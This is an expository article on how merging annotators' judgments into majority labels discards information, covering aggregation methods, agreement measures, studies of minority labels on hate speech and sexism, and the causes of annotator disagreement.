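# What is lost when annotators' judgments are merged into single labels, and whether such labels can fairly test models of diverse views

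## How several people's judgments become one label

Data annotation means attaching labels to examples, either to train a computer program or to check what it has learned. For example, a person might read a comment and mark it offensive or not offensive. Because people make mistakes and disagree, the makers of a dataset often ask several annotators (or raters) to judge the same item. Most then merge the answers into one label per item, a step called aggregation. Researchers treat the resulting labels as the correct answers and call them the gold standard.

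Merging several people's judgments into one label works well enough for tasks such as marking nouns and verbs. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, began to question the practice when they turned to irony, abuse and hate speech, where the answer may depend on who gives it. In *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know It*, Valerio Basile (2020) argued that labels that record only the most common view cannot fairly test a model built to represent several. He wanted dataset makers to publish every individual judgment, and researchers to score models against those judgments.

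### One tweet, five judgments

For *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) built a dataset of 10,753 English tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and the Black Lives Matter protests. One of their examples, slightly reworded so that nobody could trace its author, reads "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)".

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged the tweets under written guidelines. The guidelines defined offensive language as profane, rude, violent or vulgar wording meant to insult or debase a person or group, and they counted sarcasm if the writer meant to hurt. For the election tweets, workers also had to set aside their political orientation. The guidelines don't quite settle the Fox News case, because the wording is violent and has a target, but the writer takes the threat back with the word in brackets.

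Five US workers judged each tweet. To catch careless workers, the researchers put a control tweet in every batch of five, using tweets whose labels three expert linguists had agreed on. They discarded a batch if the worker got the control wrong, and discarded all of a worker's labels if their accuracy on the controls fell below 70 percent. Even after this filtering, all five workers agreed on only about 43 percent of the tweets. They split four to one on 29 percent and three to two on 28 percent. The Fox News tweet was in the last group, with three votes for "not offensive" and two for "offensive".

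At this stage the data form an annotation table, with a row for each item and a column for each annotator. In the fragment below, the tweets (without their hashtags and user tags) and the vote counts come from Leonardelli and colleagues. The dataset does not identify workers, so the assignment of votes to workers A to G is illustrative. O stands for offensive, N for not offensive, and a dash for a tweet the worker never saw.

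| Tweet | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Majority label | Share of O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stand for something or else fall for anything." | N | N | N | – | N | N | – | N | 0.0 |
| "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)" | O | – | N | N | O | – | N | N | 0.4 |
| "I love this shit!" | – | O | N | O | – | O | N | O | 0.6 |
| "You're a bumbling fool" | O | O | – | O | N | – | O | O | 0.8 |

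In a table of annotators and items, a large crowd leaves most cells empty because each worker labels only a few items. A small team of experts usually fills the whole table.

Basile calls data that still contains every individual label "pre-aggregated". The term means "before aggregation", but readers new to it may well take it to mean "aggregated in advance", which is the opposite. Other writers say "disaggregated", and "unaggregated" is the plainest term.

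Once the majority label has replaced the row of votes, the tweet can be used to test a model. The model gives one answer, and a script compares it with the gold label. A model that calls the Fox News tweet offensive is marked wrong and penalized as much as it would be for calling the first tweet in the table offensive.

A benchmark is a shared test set and scoring method that researchers use to compare their models. Accuracy, the simplest score, is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the gold label. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. About 31 percent of the tweets in this dataset are offensive by majority vote, so a model that always answered "not offensive" would be about 69 percent accurate but would never find an offensive tweet.

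F1 guards against this by combining precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's "offensive" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the offensive items that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. Suppose that 31 of 100 tweets are offensive, and that a model flags 40 tweets, 24 of them correctly. Its precision is 24/40 = 0.60, its recall is 24/31 = 0.77 and its F1 is 0.68. The model that never flags anything scores zero. Researchers often compute F1 for each label and average the results, which gives macro F1.

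The procedure has changed little. In *Swiss4Arg*, Conrad, Rezkellah and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of arguments from Swiss voting brochures. They wrote guidelines, trained twelve student annotators in a one-hour workshop and took the majority's label. They then used those labels to score how accurately two models told claims, premises and other text apart. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, working from instructions alone, reached an accuracy of 0.60. SwissBERT, a much smaller model they trained on the dataset, reached 0.87.

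### The rules for merging

Majority vote assigns the label that most annotators chose, so three votes for "not offensive" and two for "offensive" become "not offensive". An even number of annotators can produce ties; Conrad and colleagues sent their 107 ties to a designated adjudicator. Some dataset makers use a different threshold instead. If two votes out of five are enough for "offensive", the Fox News tweet's label changes to "offensive" even though the votes are the same.

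Averaging is the usual way to merge ratings on a scale (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024, *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*). For example, offensiveness scores of 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5 become 2.8.

In expert adjudication, a specialist decides the items that annotators disagree on. For example, if two annotators disagree over whether a medical answer contains an error, a doctor decides whether it does. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a paper on errors in AI-written medical text, adjudicators also check the disputed passage against authoritative published sources, which makes the ruling less dependent on one person's judgment.

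Annotators can also discuss an item until they agree, which Basile includes under "harmonization". Two people who disagree about whether the tweet "Amen! Enough of this crap!" is offensive might reread the guidelines, notice that it insults nobody in particular, and settle on "not offensive".

Voting is the most common way to merge annotators' judgments into one label. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found a simple majority rule in 48, extra annotators in 27 and discussion meetings in eight. The makers of nine datasets discarded the items on which annotators disagreed. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, looked at a wider range of text datasets and found majority voting in 34 percent of cases and manual curation in 14 percent. For 46 percent of the labelling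 datasets, they could not clearly tell what the makers had done.

A vote counts every annotator equally, although some are plainly better than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to weight annotators when the true answers are unknown. They developed it for patient records, in which different doctors may note different things about the same patient. The method starts with provisional labels, such as the majority's, and uses them to estimate how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake. It then uses those error rates to recalculate how probable each label is for each item, re-estimates the error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

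*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives a small example that carries over easily to tweets. Suppose that 20 percent of tweets are offensive. The first annotator flags 75 percent of the offensive tweets and 40 percent of the harmless ones, the second flags 65 and 30 percent, and the third flags 90 and 20 percent. The first two call a certain tweet offensive and the third does not. If the tweet is offensive, the third annotator has made a rare mistake, and the combined probability is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. If it is harmless, the first two have made mistakes that they often make, and the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The second figure is 89 percent of the sum of the two, so the method gives the tweet an 11 percent chance of being offensive, even though two of the three annotators flagged it.

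Aggregation models are elegant, but dataset makers rarely use them. Klie and colleagues found only two publications that did, which they consider odd because several studies have obtained better gold standards from such models than from voting. But the evidence is mixed. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), in which the annotators are eleven language models, uses a plain vote, partly because earlier studies found that voting does better when there are ten to twenty fairly reliable annotators.

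### Why voting seemed sound

The best argument for voting dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem about juries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry gives its modern form. The theorem assumes that one of two answers is correct, whatever the voters think, and that each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right. It also assumes that the voters are independent, so whether one is right doesn't affect how likely the others are to be right. Under these conditions, the probability of a correct majority rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

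Take five annotators who are each right 70 percent of the time. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The sum is 0.837, so a majority vote of five people cuts the error rate from 30 percent for one person to about 16 percent. With eleven people, it falls to about 8 percent. This makes majority voting very attractive to anyone who has to buy labels from strangers at a few cents each.

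The benefit of majority voting depends on each annotator being right more than half the time and on their errors being independent. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, as may happen with items that mislead most people, a majority of five is right only 32 percent of the time, which is worse than a single annotator. Annotators who never speak to each other can still make the same errors because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, shared evidence, concepts and language push their votes the same way. If five annotators are each right 70 percent of the time but always make the same mistakes, their majority is also right 70 percent of the time, no more often than one of them alone. Guidelines and training workshops may make each annotator more accurate, but they may also make the remaining errors common to all.

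The remaining condition is that a correct label exists. Dawid and Skene's method does not assume that annotators are equally good, but it still assigns every item one true category and counts departures from it as errors. According to Wang and colleagues, majority voting assumes that a true label is obtainable and worth having, and that the annotators' consensus reflects it. Basile denies that highly subjective tasks have a single truth, arguing that people may differ about what is offensive without any of them being mistaken.

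### Measuring agreement

Before merging the labels, dataset makers usually report how much the annotators agreed. For two annotators, percent agreement is the share of items that both labeled the same way. Its weakness is that it includes agreement by chance, which happens more often when one label is common.

Cohen's kappa, a measure for two annotators, corrects for this. Suppose two people label 100 tweets. Both say "offensive" on 20 and "not offensive" on 60. They disagree on the other 20, with each person calling 10 of them offensive, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each person used "offensive" 30 percent of the time. Two people who labeled at random in those proportions would agree with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance: (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. A value of 1 means perfect agreement,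 and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Fleiss's kappa applies the same idea to several annotators when every item has the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for missing labels and for ordered or numerical ones, so it suits crowdsourced tables. Krippendorff considered data reliable at 0.8 and allowed only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. The Swiss brochures, with an alpha of 0.548 for claims and premises, fail that standard, as do most of the datasets for which Klie and colleagues found an alpha. Klie and colleagues add, however, that all such thresholds are arbitrary.

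Researchers read these numbers in two ways. Some treat them as a sign of data quality, reasoning that careful people with clear guidelines should agree. Passonneau and Carpenter object that agreement is not accuracy, since two people can make the same mistake. Kappa can also be low for good data. If two annotators each put 95 percent of the items in the same class, their expected chance agreement is 90.5 percent, so a pair who agree on 90 percent of the items has a kappa slightly below zero.

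Models can score higher than the rate at which annotators agree with each other, so the second reading, which treats agreement as a ceiling on performance, is false as a general rule. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, ran simulations in which models beat the agreement between annotators, even when the annotators were noisy. The jury arithmetic shows how. Two annotators who are each right 70 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question agree on 58 percent of items (0.49 when both are right, plus 0.09 when both are wrong). A model that always found the true label would match the majority of five such annotators on 84 percent of items.

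*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) makes the same point about averaged essay marks, which contain less noise than one examiner's. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) gives an example with real annotators, in which four people and an automatic judge scored 168 images. The judge's kappa with each person was between 0.53 and 0.58. Its kappa with the majority label was 0.73, higher than the kappa between any two of the people.

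## What a single label discards, and whose judgments go missing

A majority label records only which answer won. Merging discards the rest of the vote in one step, so it is easy to overlook that several different kinds of information are lost.

Most obviously, a single label discards how close the vote was. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had three native speakers of the relevant dialect judge whether each of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic was sexist. After a majority vote, a comment that two of the three called sexist gets the same label as one that all three called sexist.

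If there are more than two labels, the majority label also hides what the outvoted annotators chose. HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 posts, each of which three crowdworkers marked as hate speech, offensive or normal. When two of them say "offensive", the third may have thought the post much worse, or harmless. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the workers split on 48.7 percent of the training posts. In the test set they split on 950 posts, and on 405 of these everyone chose either "hate speech" or "offensive". A content moderator would want to know that nobody marked those 405 posts normal. Splits were most common on posts with the majority label "offensive" (68 percent, against 51 percent for hate speech and 36 percent for normal), though one would expect that of a middle category, since annotators can disagree with it in either direction.

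Where annotators may tick several labels, it also matters which ones they ticked together. Suppose that two of four readers find both joy and sadness in a sentence and the other two find neither. Each emotion then has a share of one half. The shares are the same if two readers find only joy and the other two find only sadness, although these readers all agree that the sentence expresses emotion and disagree only about which one. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, examined three sets of emotion labels and found that vote shares keep the frequency of each label but lose these combinations and the habits of individual annotators.

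Merging usually also discards the number of people behind a label. A share of 0.4 can come from two people out of five or from twelve out of thirty, and one of the datasets that Öhman and colleagues used has anywhere from five to thirty ratings per item. Another, on Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, had three annotators, one of whom named an emotion for only 184 of the 1,677 passages. The annotators had a separate option for "no emotion", but it is easy to mistake a blank for that answer once the labels are merged. Published papers often leave out the number of annotators as well. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) examined 45 machine learning papers whose authors had collected their own human labels, and in 31 of them could not determine how many people had labeled each item.

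Readers learn even less about who the annotators were. Of the 135 hate speech datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 78 come with no demographic information about their annotators. Age and gender are available for 33 datasets each, and political leanings for three. A panel's make-up can determine the result in advance. Bazaid and Zubiaga's panels each consisted of two men and one woman, so whenever the votes divide by gender, the majority label is the men's. Because Bazaid and Zubiaga kept the individual labels, anyone can check how often that happened.

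A majority label doesn't record who dissented on each item or whether the same people repeatedly dissented together. This information is a large part of what is lost when annotators' judgments are merged.

### Counting the loss in bits

Five people who each answer yes or no can produce 2⁵ = 32 patterns of answers. If all the patterns are equally likely, the full pattern carries five bits of information. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely.

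The number of yes votes can be anything from zero to five, with probabilities of 1/32, 5/32, 10/32, 10/32, 5/32 and 1/32. This count alone carries about 2.2 bits of information, which is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over those probabilities. The majority label carries one bit, so majority voting discards four of the five bits. Only about 1.2 of those four concern how close the vote was, and the other 2.8 concern who voted which way.

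Real votes differ from coin tosses. In Leonardelli and colleagues' dataset, five workers judged whether each tweet was offensive. The majority label carries 0.89 bits of information, given how often the workers split and how often the majority found a tweet offensive. The closeness of the vote adds at most 1.56 bits, and the identity of the dissenters adds at most 1.60, since a lone dissenter can be any of five people and a pair any of ten.

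The last figure is an upper limit because it is calculated as if every worker were equally likely to dissent. If the same two people always dissent, anyone who knows who dissented on one tweet can guess who will dissent on the next, and the number of bits falls. But that pattern is also information about the annotators, and it can't be recovered from the label or the closeness of the vote.

### Two tables with the same labels

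Suppose five annotators, A1, A2, A3, B1 and B2, label ten tweets offensive (O) or not offensive (N). They all label tweets 1 to 3 offensive and tweets 4 to 6 not offensive, and they split three to two on the last four.

Table 1: B1 and B2 dissent together every time

| Item | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | Majority label | Share of O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | O | O | O | O | O | O | 1.0 |
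| 4, 5, 6 | N | N | N | N | N | N | 0.0 |
| 7 | N | N | N | O | O | N | 0.4 |
| 8 | N | N | N | O | O | N | 0.4 |
| 9 | N | N | N | O | O | N | 0.4 |
| 10 | N | N | N | O | O | N | 0.4 |

Table 2: the dissenters change from item to item

| Item | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | Majority label | Share of O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | O | O | O | O | O | O | 1.0 |
| 4, 5, 6 | N | N | N | N | N | N | 0.0 |
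| 7 | O | O | N | N | N | N | 0.4 |
| 8 | N | N | O | O | N | N | 0.4 |
| 9 | O | N | N | N | O | N | 0.4 |
| 10 | N | O | O | N | N | N | 0.4 |

Both tables have the same majority labels and the same soft labels, which are the shares in the last column. They also have the same Fleiss's kappa, 0.52, because its formula uses only the number of votes for each label on each item.

Yet the tables describe quite different groups of people. In Table 1, B1 and B2 each agree with the majority on 6 of the 10 items, while the other three annotators agree with it on all 10. In Table 2, B1 and B2 each agree with the majority on 9 items and the others on 8, so everyone is sometimes outvoted. Soft labels record how divided the annotators were on each item but not who disagreed, which matters when researchers score models on such data.

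The pattern is easy to find from the individual labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a method that clusters annotators by distance, defined as one minus the rate at which a pair agrees. These distances can't be calculated from the soft labels. In Table 1, the distance is zero within the A group and within the B group, and 0.4 between any A and any B. In Table 2, the distances range from 0.1 to 0.4, with no obvious clusters.

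Merging the votes with Dawid and Skene's method, which weights annotators by their estimated error rates, doesn't preserve B1 and B2's judgments either. The method would start from the majority labels in Table 1. It would give A1, A2 and A3 an error rate of zero, and B1 and B2 a false alarm rate of four in seven, so B1 and B2's flags would count for less in the next round. *NUTMEG* (2025) reports the same effect on a larger scale. The more often a minority population disagreed with the majority, the worse standard models became at recovering the minority's label, although they stayed accurate for the majority. *NUTMEG* proposes estimating a separate label for each population, which requires knowing which population each annotator belongs to.

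### How well the majority represents each annotator

The data in Tables 1 and 2 are invented. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) analyzed three real datasets that still had their individual labels, to see how evenly the majority labels represent the annotators. The last two columns below are calculated from the others.

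| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Judgments | Judgments per item | Judgments per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27,665 | 18 | 86,529 | 3.1 | 4,807 |
| Sentiment | 14,071 | 1,481 | 59,240 | 4.2 | 40 |
| Emotion | 58,011 | 82 | 211,225 | 3.6 | 2,576 |

They turned these into eight yes-or-no tasks: hate speech, positive or negative sentiment, and the presence of anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Each item's majority label was the one at least half of its annotators had chosen. They then calculated Cohen's kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels, using only the items that annotator had judged.

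If the majority label represented all annotators equally well, these kappas would be similar. They were for joy, and to some extent for sadness. But for disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3, and for sentiment, more than 450 of the 1,481 had very low agreement with the majority. The majority label is therefore a poor guide to the judgments of roughly a third of the annotators in each of these two tasks.

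The low kappas don't show that a third of the annotators held a distinct view of disgust. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that carelessness or misunderstanding the task would also lower an annotator's kappa. Disgust is one of 28 labels in the emotion data, so it is probably rare, and rarity alone can lower kappa. Öhman and colleagues compared how many labels each of the same 82 annotators chose with how many others chose on the same items, and found that some annotators chose far fewer. An annotator who rarely chooses any label will often leave out "disgust" when the majority chooses it, even if they share the majority's view of disgust.

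The second half of the study tests whether the majority label represents some social groups better than others. Only the sentiment data had the necessary information. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label, and Black annotators had 0.37, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Agreement did not differ significantly between men and women or among political groups, although moderates (0.42) scored slightly higher than conservatives (0.40) and liberals (0.38).

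This study is rather weak evidence that majority voting silences minorities, though it is often cited for that claim. The gap of 0.05 is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which is 0.26 for White annotators and 0.27 for Black annotators. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, then in about 45 percent of randomly chosen pairs of one Black and one White annotator, the Black annotator would agree with the majority more. Part of the spread is sampling error, since each kappa in the sentiment data is calculated from only about 40 judgments.

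Each person's own vote also helps form the majority with which it is compared, which raises their agreement. If five people toss coins, each of them matches the majority whenever at least two of the other four toss the same side, which happens 69 percent of the time. That gives each person a kappa of 0.375 with the majority, even though the tosses are random. The averages of 0.37 and 0.42 are close to this figure, although the comparison is rough, because the sentiment items had about four judgments each and people don't judge sentiment at random. Comparing each person with the majority of the others would have avoided the problem and lowered most of the scores, so the count of 27 annotators below 0.3 on disgust is, if anything, too low.

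Prabhakaran and colleagues also report a test for racial groups that doesn't match the size of their dataset, F(2, 2387) = 3.77. With three groups, the second number in the brackets should be the number of annotators minus three, which implies 2,390 people, but the dataset has 1,481. If some people entered the test more than once, their scores were not independent and the p-value is too low. The overall p-value for race was 0.02, already above the 0.017 that a standard correction for running three tests (race, gender and politics) would require.

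Differences between individual annotators are therefore much better established than differences between groups. This still supports keeping individual labels, because merging them discards a dissenter's judgment whether or not the dissenter belongs to a recognizable group.

Agreement scores also don't show what the groups disagree about. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examines this using 350 chatbot conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people. The method takes each demographic group's majority label and fits a short list of rules that predicts when the group calls a response unsafe. In one conversation, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replies warmly about the wonders of nature and changes the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials considered the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. A single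 majority label for all 123 people would hide that split. The paper explicitly makes no claim that demographic identity causes such judgments.

### What happened to minority labels on sexism

Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, examined which kinds of judgment are outvoted, using two English datasets on sexism. EDOS contains 20,000 posts from Gab and Reddit, each labelled by three annotators, and sorts sexist posts into eleven fine-grained classes. In "Call me sexist, but...", five annotators labelled each tweet as sexist or not sexist. The study used the 5,700 tweets from this dataset that had individual labels available.

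Besides the majority label and, for EDOS, an expert's label, they gave each post a minority label, the one that the fewest annotators had chosen. This is the same as the majority label when annotators were unanimous, and otherwise shows a judgment that the majority had overruled. One post joked that women must be good at stunt work, since one of them had driven into a garage door. The majority labelled it a "descriptive attack" and the minority labelled it a "backhanded compliment".

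For five classes of sexism that are hard to spot or especially harmful, the shares of EDOS posts differed widely:

| Class | Minority label (%) | Majority label (%) | Expert label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of harm | 2.45 | 0.92 | 1.75 |
| Dehumanization and sexual objectification | 10.33 | 6.54 | 5.69 |
| Backhanded compliments | 3.41 | 0.71 | 1.35 |
| Condescending explanations | 4.59 | 0.92 | 1.15 |
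| Supporting mistreatment of individual women | 5.36 | 1.79 | 2.08 |

Together these classes make up 26 percent of the minority labels, 11 percent of the majority labels and 12 percent of the expert's. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the minority often notices what most annotators overlook.

That may be so, but the comparison would look similar if the minority were just making mistakes. An annotator who picked at random among eleven classes would choose each about 9 percent of the time, and those choices would usually end up in the minority. Most of these classes occur far less often than that by majority vote. The contrast is also much weaker in the study's breakdown of its test data, where condescending explanations make up 3.3 percent of the majority labels and 4.1 percent of the minority labels.

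To check for noise, Pandya and colleagues drew 100 disputed posts from each dataset and had an expert judge whether each disagreement was "valid", meaning that somebody could explain and justify it. The expert found 69 percent valid in the tweets and 76 percent in EDOS, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 matched the expert's judgment in 87 percent of cases. The test is lenient, since a determined reader can justify many labels. The reasons for the disagreements are more informative than the percentages. In the tweets, people differed over whether compliments about women's delicacy are sexist, which is a real difference of view. In EDOS, most valid disagreements arose because a post fitted several classes and the annotators could choose only one. If a post both dehumanizes women and contains a slur, two annotators who see the same things in it may still choose different labels, and the majority vote then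 discards a label that is also correct.

The researchers then trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on each version of the labels. In the tweet data, switching from majority to minority labels raised the share of posts labeled sexist by only three percentage points, from 31 to 34 percent, but it changed the models' predictions far more. BERT classified 31 percent of the tweets as sexist after training on majority labels and 43 percent after training on minority labels. For RoBERTa, the figures were 28 and 49 percent.

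In EDOS, both models rarely predicted some classes after training on majority labels. Condescending explanations make up 3.3 percent of the majority labels in the test data but only 0.15 percent of each model's predictions. Support for the mistreatment of individual women makes up 2.8 percent of the majority labels but under 1 percent of each model's predictions. After training on minority labels, RoBERTa predicted condescending explanations for 2.5 percent of posts. Both models, however, predicted threats more often after training on majority labels.

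Pandya and colleagues describe this as models amplifying the bias of the labels. Poor learning is probably part of the explanation. On the eleven classes, the models trained on majority labels had a macro F1 of only 26 to 28 percent, and a model that has learned poorly tends to predict common classes. On the tweets, macro F1 dropped from about 83 percent with majority labels to about 68 percent with minority labels, so the minority labels were harder to learn, as expected if they contain more noise. Pandya and colleagues suggest that dataset makers choose a rule to suit their purpose, and at least check how it changes the distribution of labels. They don't recommend minority labels as a standard practice.

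### Judgments that nobody collected

The main point that *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) adds is that keeping every vote can't recover an opinion that never became a vote. The paper analyzes 346 studies that dealt substantively with how people annotate data, selected from 30,897 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at seven conferences on machine learning, language processing, human-computer interaction and AI ethics.

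Much of the loss they describe happens before any aggregation. Most annotation platforms require a desktop computer, which excludes the roughly 60 percent of potential contributors in emerging economies who have only a smartphone. Workers who fear they won't be paid choose the label they think the client wants. People checking a machine-suggested label tend to confirm it if it looks plausible. In all these cases, the annotation table may include every vote and still lack these people's own views.

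Munir and colleagues also object to treating annotators as "noisy sensors" that all measure the same quantity with some error, a view on which removing outliers improves the measurement. They argue that valuing high agreement scores encourages researchers to remove dissenting annotators, and that outliers are sometimes the cases that experts and frontline workers consider most important. Small groups can also disappear for statistical reasons. Munir and colleagues cite a study which found that in 42 percent of experiments, researchers left out minorities during data preparation by dropping categories with few members. Even Prabhakaran and colleagues, who were looking for neglected perspectives, had to omit groups with fewer than 50 annotators, including two Middle Eastern annotators, four Native Hawaiians or Pacific Islanders and one non-binary person.

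The review is less convincing on the size and direction of the loss. Munir and colleagues assert that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective, but the sentiment data showed a small gap by race and no significant gap by gender, and the sexism study had no information about the annotators' identities. They grouped papers by theme and interpreted them without pooling measurements, so their review is better as a catalog of how judgments go missing than as an estimate of how many do. The most concrete figure they quote comes from work on simulated juries, in which changing the jury's demographic make-up changed 14 percent of the verdicts on toxic comments.

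### The cost of merging when everyone shares one standard

There is a case for keeping individual labels even when annotators all share the same perspective. In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) analyzed a mathematical model of such annotators and found that merging their labels still does damage.

In the model, an item is a list of numbers x, such as measurements of an image or a text. All annotators share the same list of weights θ*. The weighted sum t = ⟨θ*, x⟩ is large and positive for an obvious yes, large and negative for an obvious no, and near zero for a borderline item. In the simplest version, each annotator independently says yes with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ), so annotators agree on obvious items and split on borderline ones only by chance.

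A researcher can estimate θ* by fitting a logistic regression, the standard method for this kind of curve, either to every individual label or to the majority labels alone. The direction of the weights determines which items fall on the yes side, and their length determines how quickly the probability climbs from one half toward certainty. The right direction is enough for good classification, but calibration, where the stated probabilities match how often people say yes, also requires the right length.

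The main result assumes that the model is correct and the items follow a bell-shaped distribution. As the number of annotators per item, m, grows, the variance of the estimated direction shrinks in proportion to 1/m when the researcher uses all the labels, but only in proportion to 1/√m when she uses majority labels. With 25 annotators, and ignoring constants, those factors are 1/25 and 1/5. Majority labels do worse because a majority of many people is almost certain to go one way unless the item is very close to the borderline. Items with a near-certain majority provide little information about the weights, and only about one item in √m is still in doubt.

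Calibration suffers more. The estimated length approaches the true one when the model is fitted to all the labels, but it grows like √m with majority labels, so more annotators make the model more overconfident. If each annotator has a 60 percent chance of calling a tweet offensive, a model fitted to all the labels can learn that figure. But a majority of five annotators will call the tweet offensive 68 percent of the time, and a majority of 25 will do so 85 percent of the time. A model fitted to majority labels learns these higher figures, which are the probabilities of a vote's outcome rather than of one person's judgment.

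Majority labels have one advantage in this theory. If the assumed curve is wrong, or if annotators differ in how their answers depend on the clarity of the case, the estimate from all the labels stops improving as annotators are added, while the estimate from majority labels keeps improving at its slower rate. Majority voting is therefore a sensible precaution for someone who has no good model of how people answer and only needs to know which side of the line each item falls on. The loss in accuracy from using it is small when most items are close to a coin toss and large when most are easy.

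Cheng and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover the length of the weights from majority labels alone without knowing both the number of annotators, m, and the curve, because a different number of annotators with a different curve would have produced exactly the same labels. A paper that omits how many people judged each item therefore leaves out information its readers would need for calibration.

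The experiments agree with the theory, within limits. One used 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, with 39 labels for each photograph. Both methods classified better as the number of annotators rose, but the one using all the labels had lower classification and calibration errors. Another experiment used 10,000 small images with about 50 labels each. The methods hardly differed on the full set, since annotators were unanimous on more than 80 percent of the images. On the 441 images where agreement was at most 90 percent, using all the labels gave the better classifier. In a test with simulated annotators, Dawid and Skene's method did better than majority voting but not as well as keeping every label.

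In the HateXplain study, a partial check on real opinions, Muhumuza and colleagues trained one model on majority labels and another on soft labels. When the models were wrong about posts on the border between hate speech and offensiveness, their average confidence was 0.71 with majority labels and 0.65 with soft labels, a difference in the direction the theory predicts. Overall accuracy was 0.691 for both. The theory does not predict a large gain with only three annotators per post.

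The shared weights also limit the theory. If annotators share one standard and are equally reliable, the number of yes votes is as useful as the full row, because it makes no difference who cast them. Cheng and colleagues extend the model to annotators of differing reliability, but it then uses identity only to decide how far to trust each person. This version would treat B1 and B2 in Table 1 as two unreliable annotators. Their matching votes are evidence against carelessness, because two people who each flagged four of the seven tweets at random would pick the same four only once in 35 times. But a shared misreading of the guidelines would produce the same table as a shared view of what is offensive.

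## When disagreement is error, ambiguity or a difference of view

The case against aggregation depends on why annotators disagree. If B1 and B2 in the first invented table misread the guidelines, the majority label discards only their mistake, and a test that kept their votes would penalize models for correct answers.

### Where disagreement comes from

Some disagreements are slips. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences and explain each label. The task, natural language inference, was to decide whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). One premise stated that "they" had made little effort to convert people in Asia to Christianity despite the Jesuits' presence there, and the hypothesis stated that the Jesuits had helped to convert them.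 All four annotators chose contradiction, but one also chose entailment, explaining that the speaker does not understand. Neither sentence mentions a speaker, so the explanation probably belonged to another item, and the annotator who wrote it later rejected it.

Gaps in the instructions also cause disagreement. Fleisig and colleagues mention annotators who differed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird. Dataset creators usually know which answer they want, and one more line in the guidelines would resolve the disagreement.

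A guideline helps less when an item has more than one correct reading. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". English speakers differ on what counts as a sandwich. A guideline that picked one answer would make the labels agree, but it would not make the other answer wrong.

Annotators who lack context have to guess. Fleisig and colleagues report that people judge tweets differently once they know the author's probable race or dialect. Judgments also depend on the purpose of the labels. In one experiment that Fleisig and colleagues describe, people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited.

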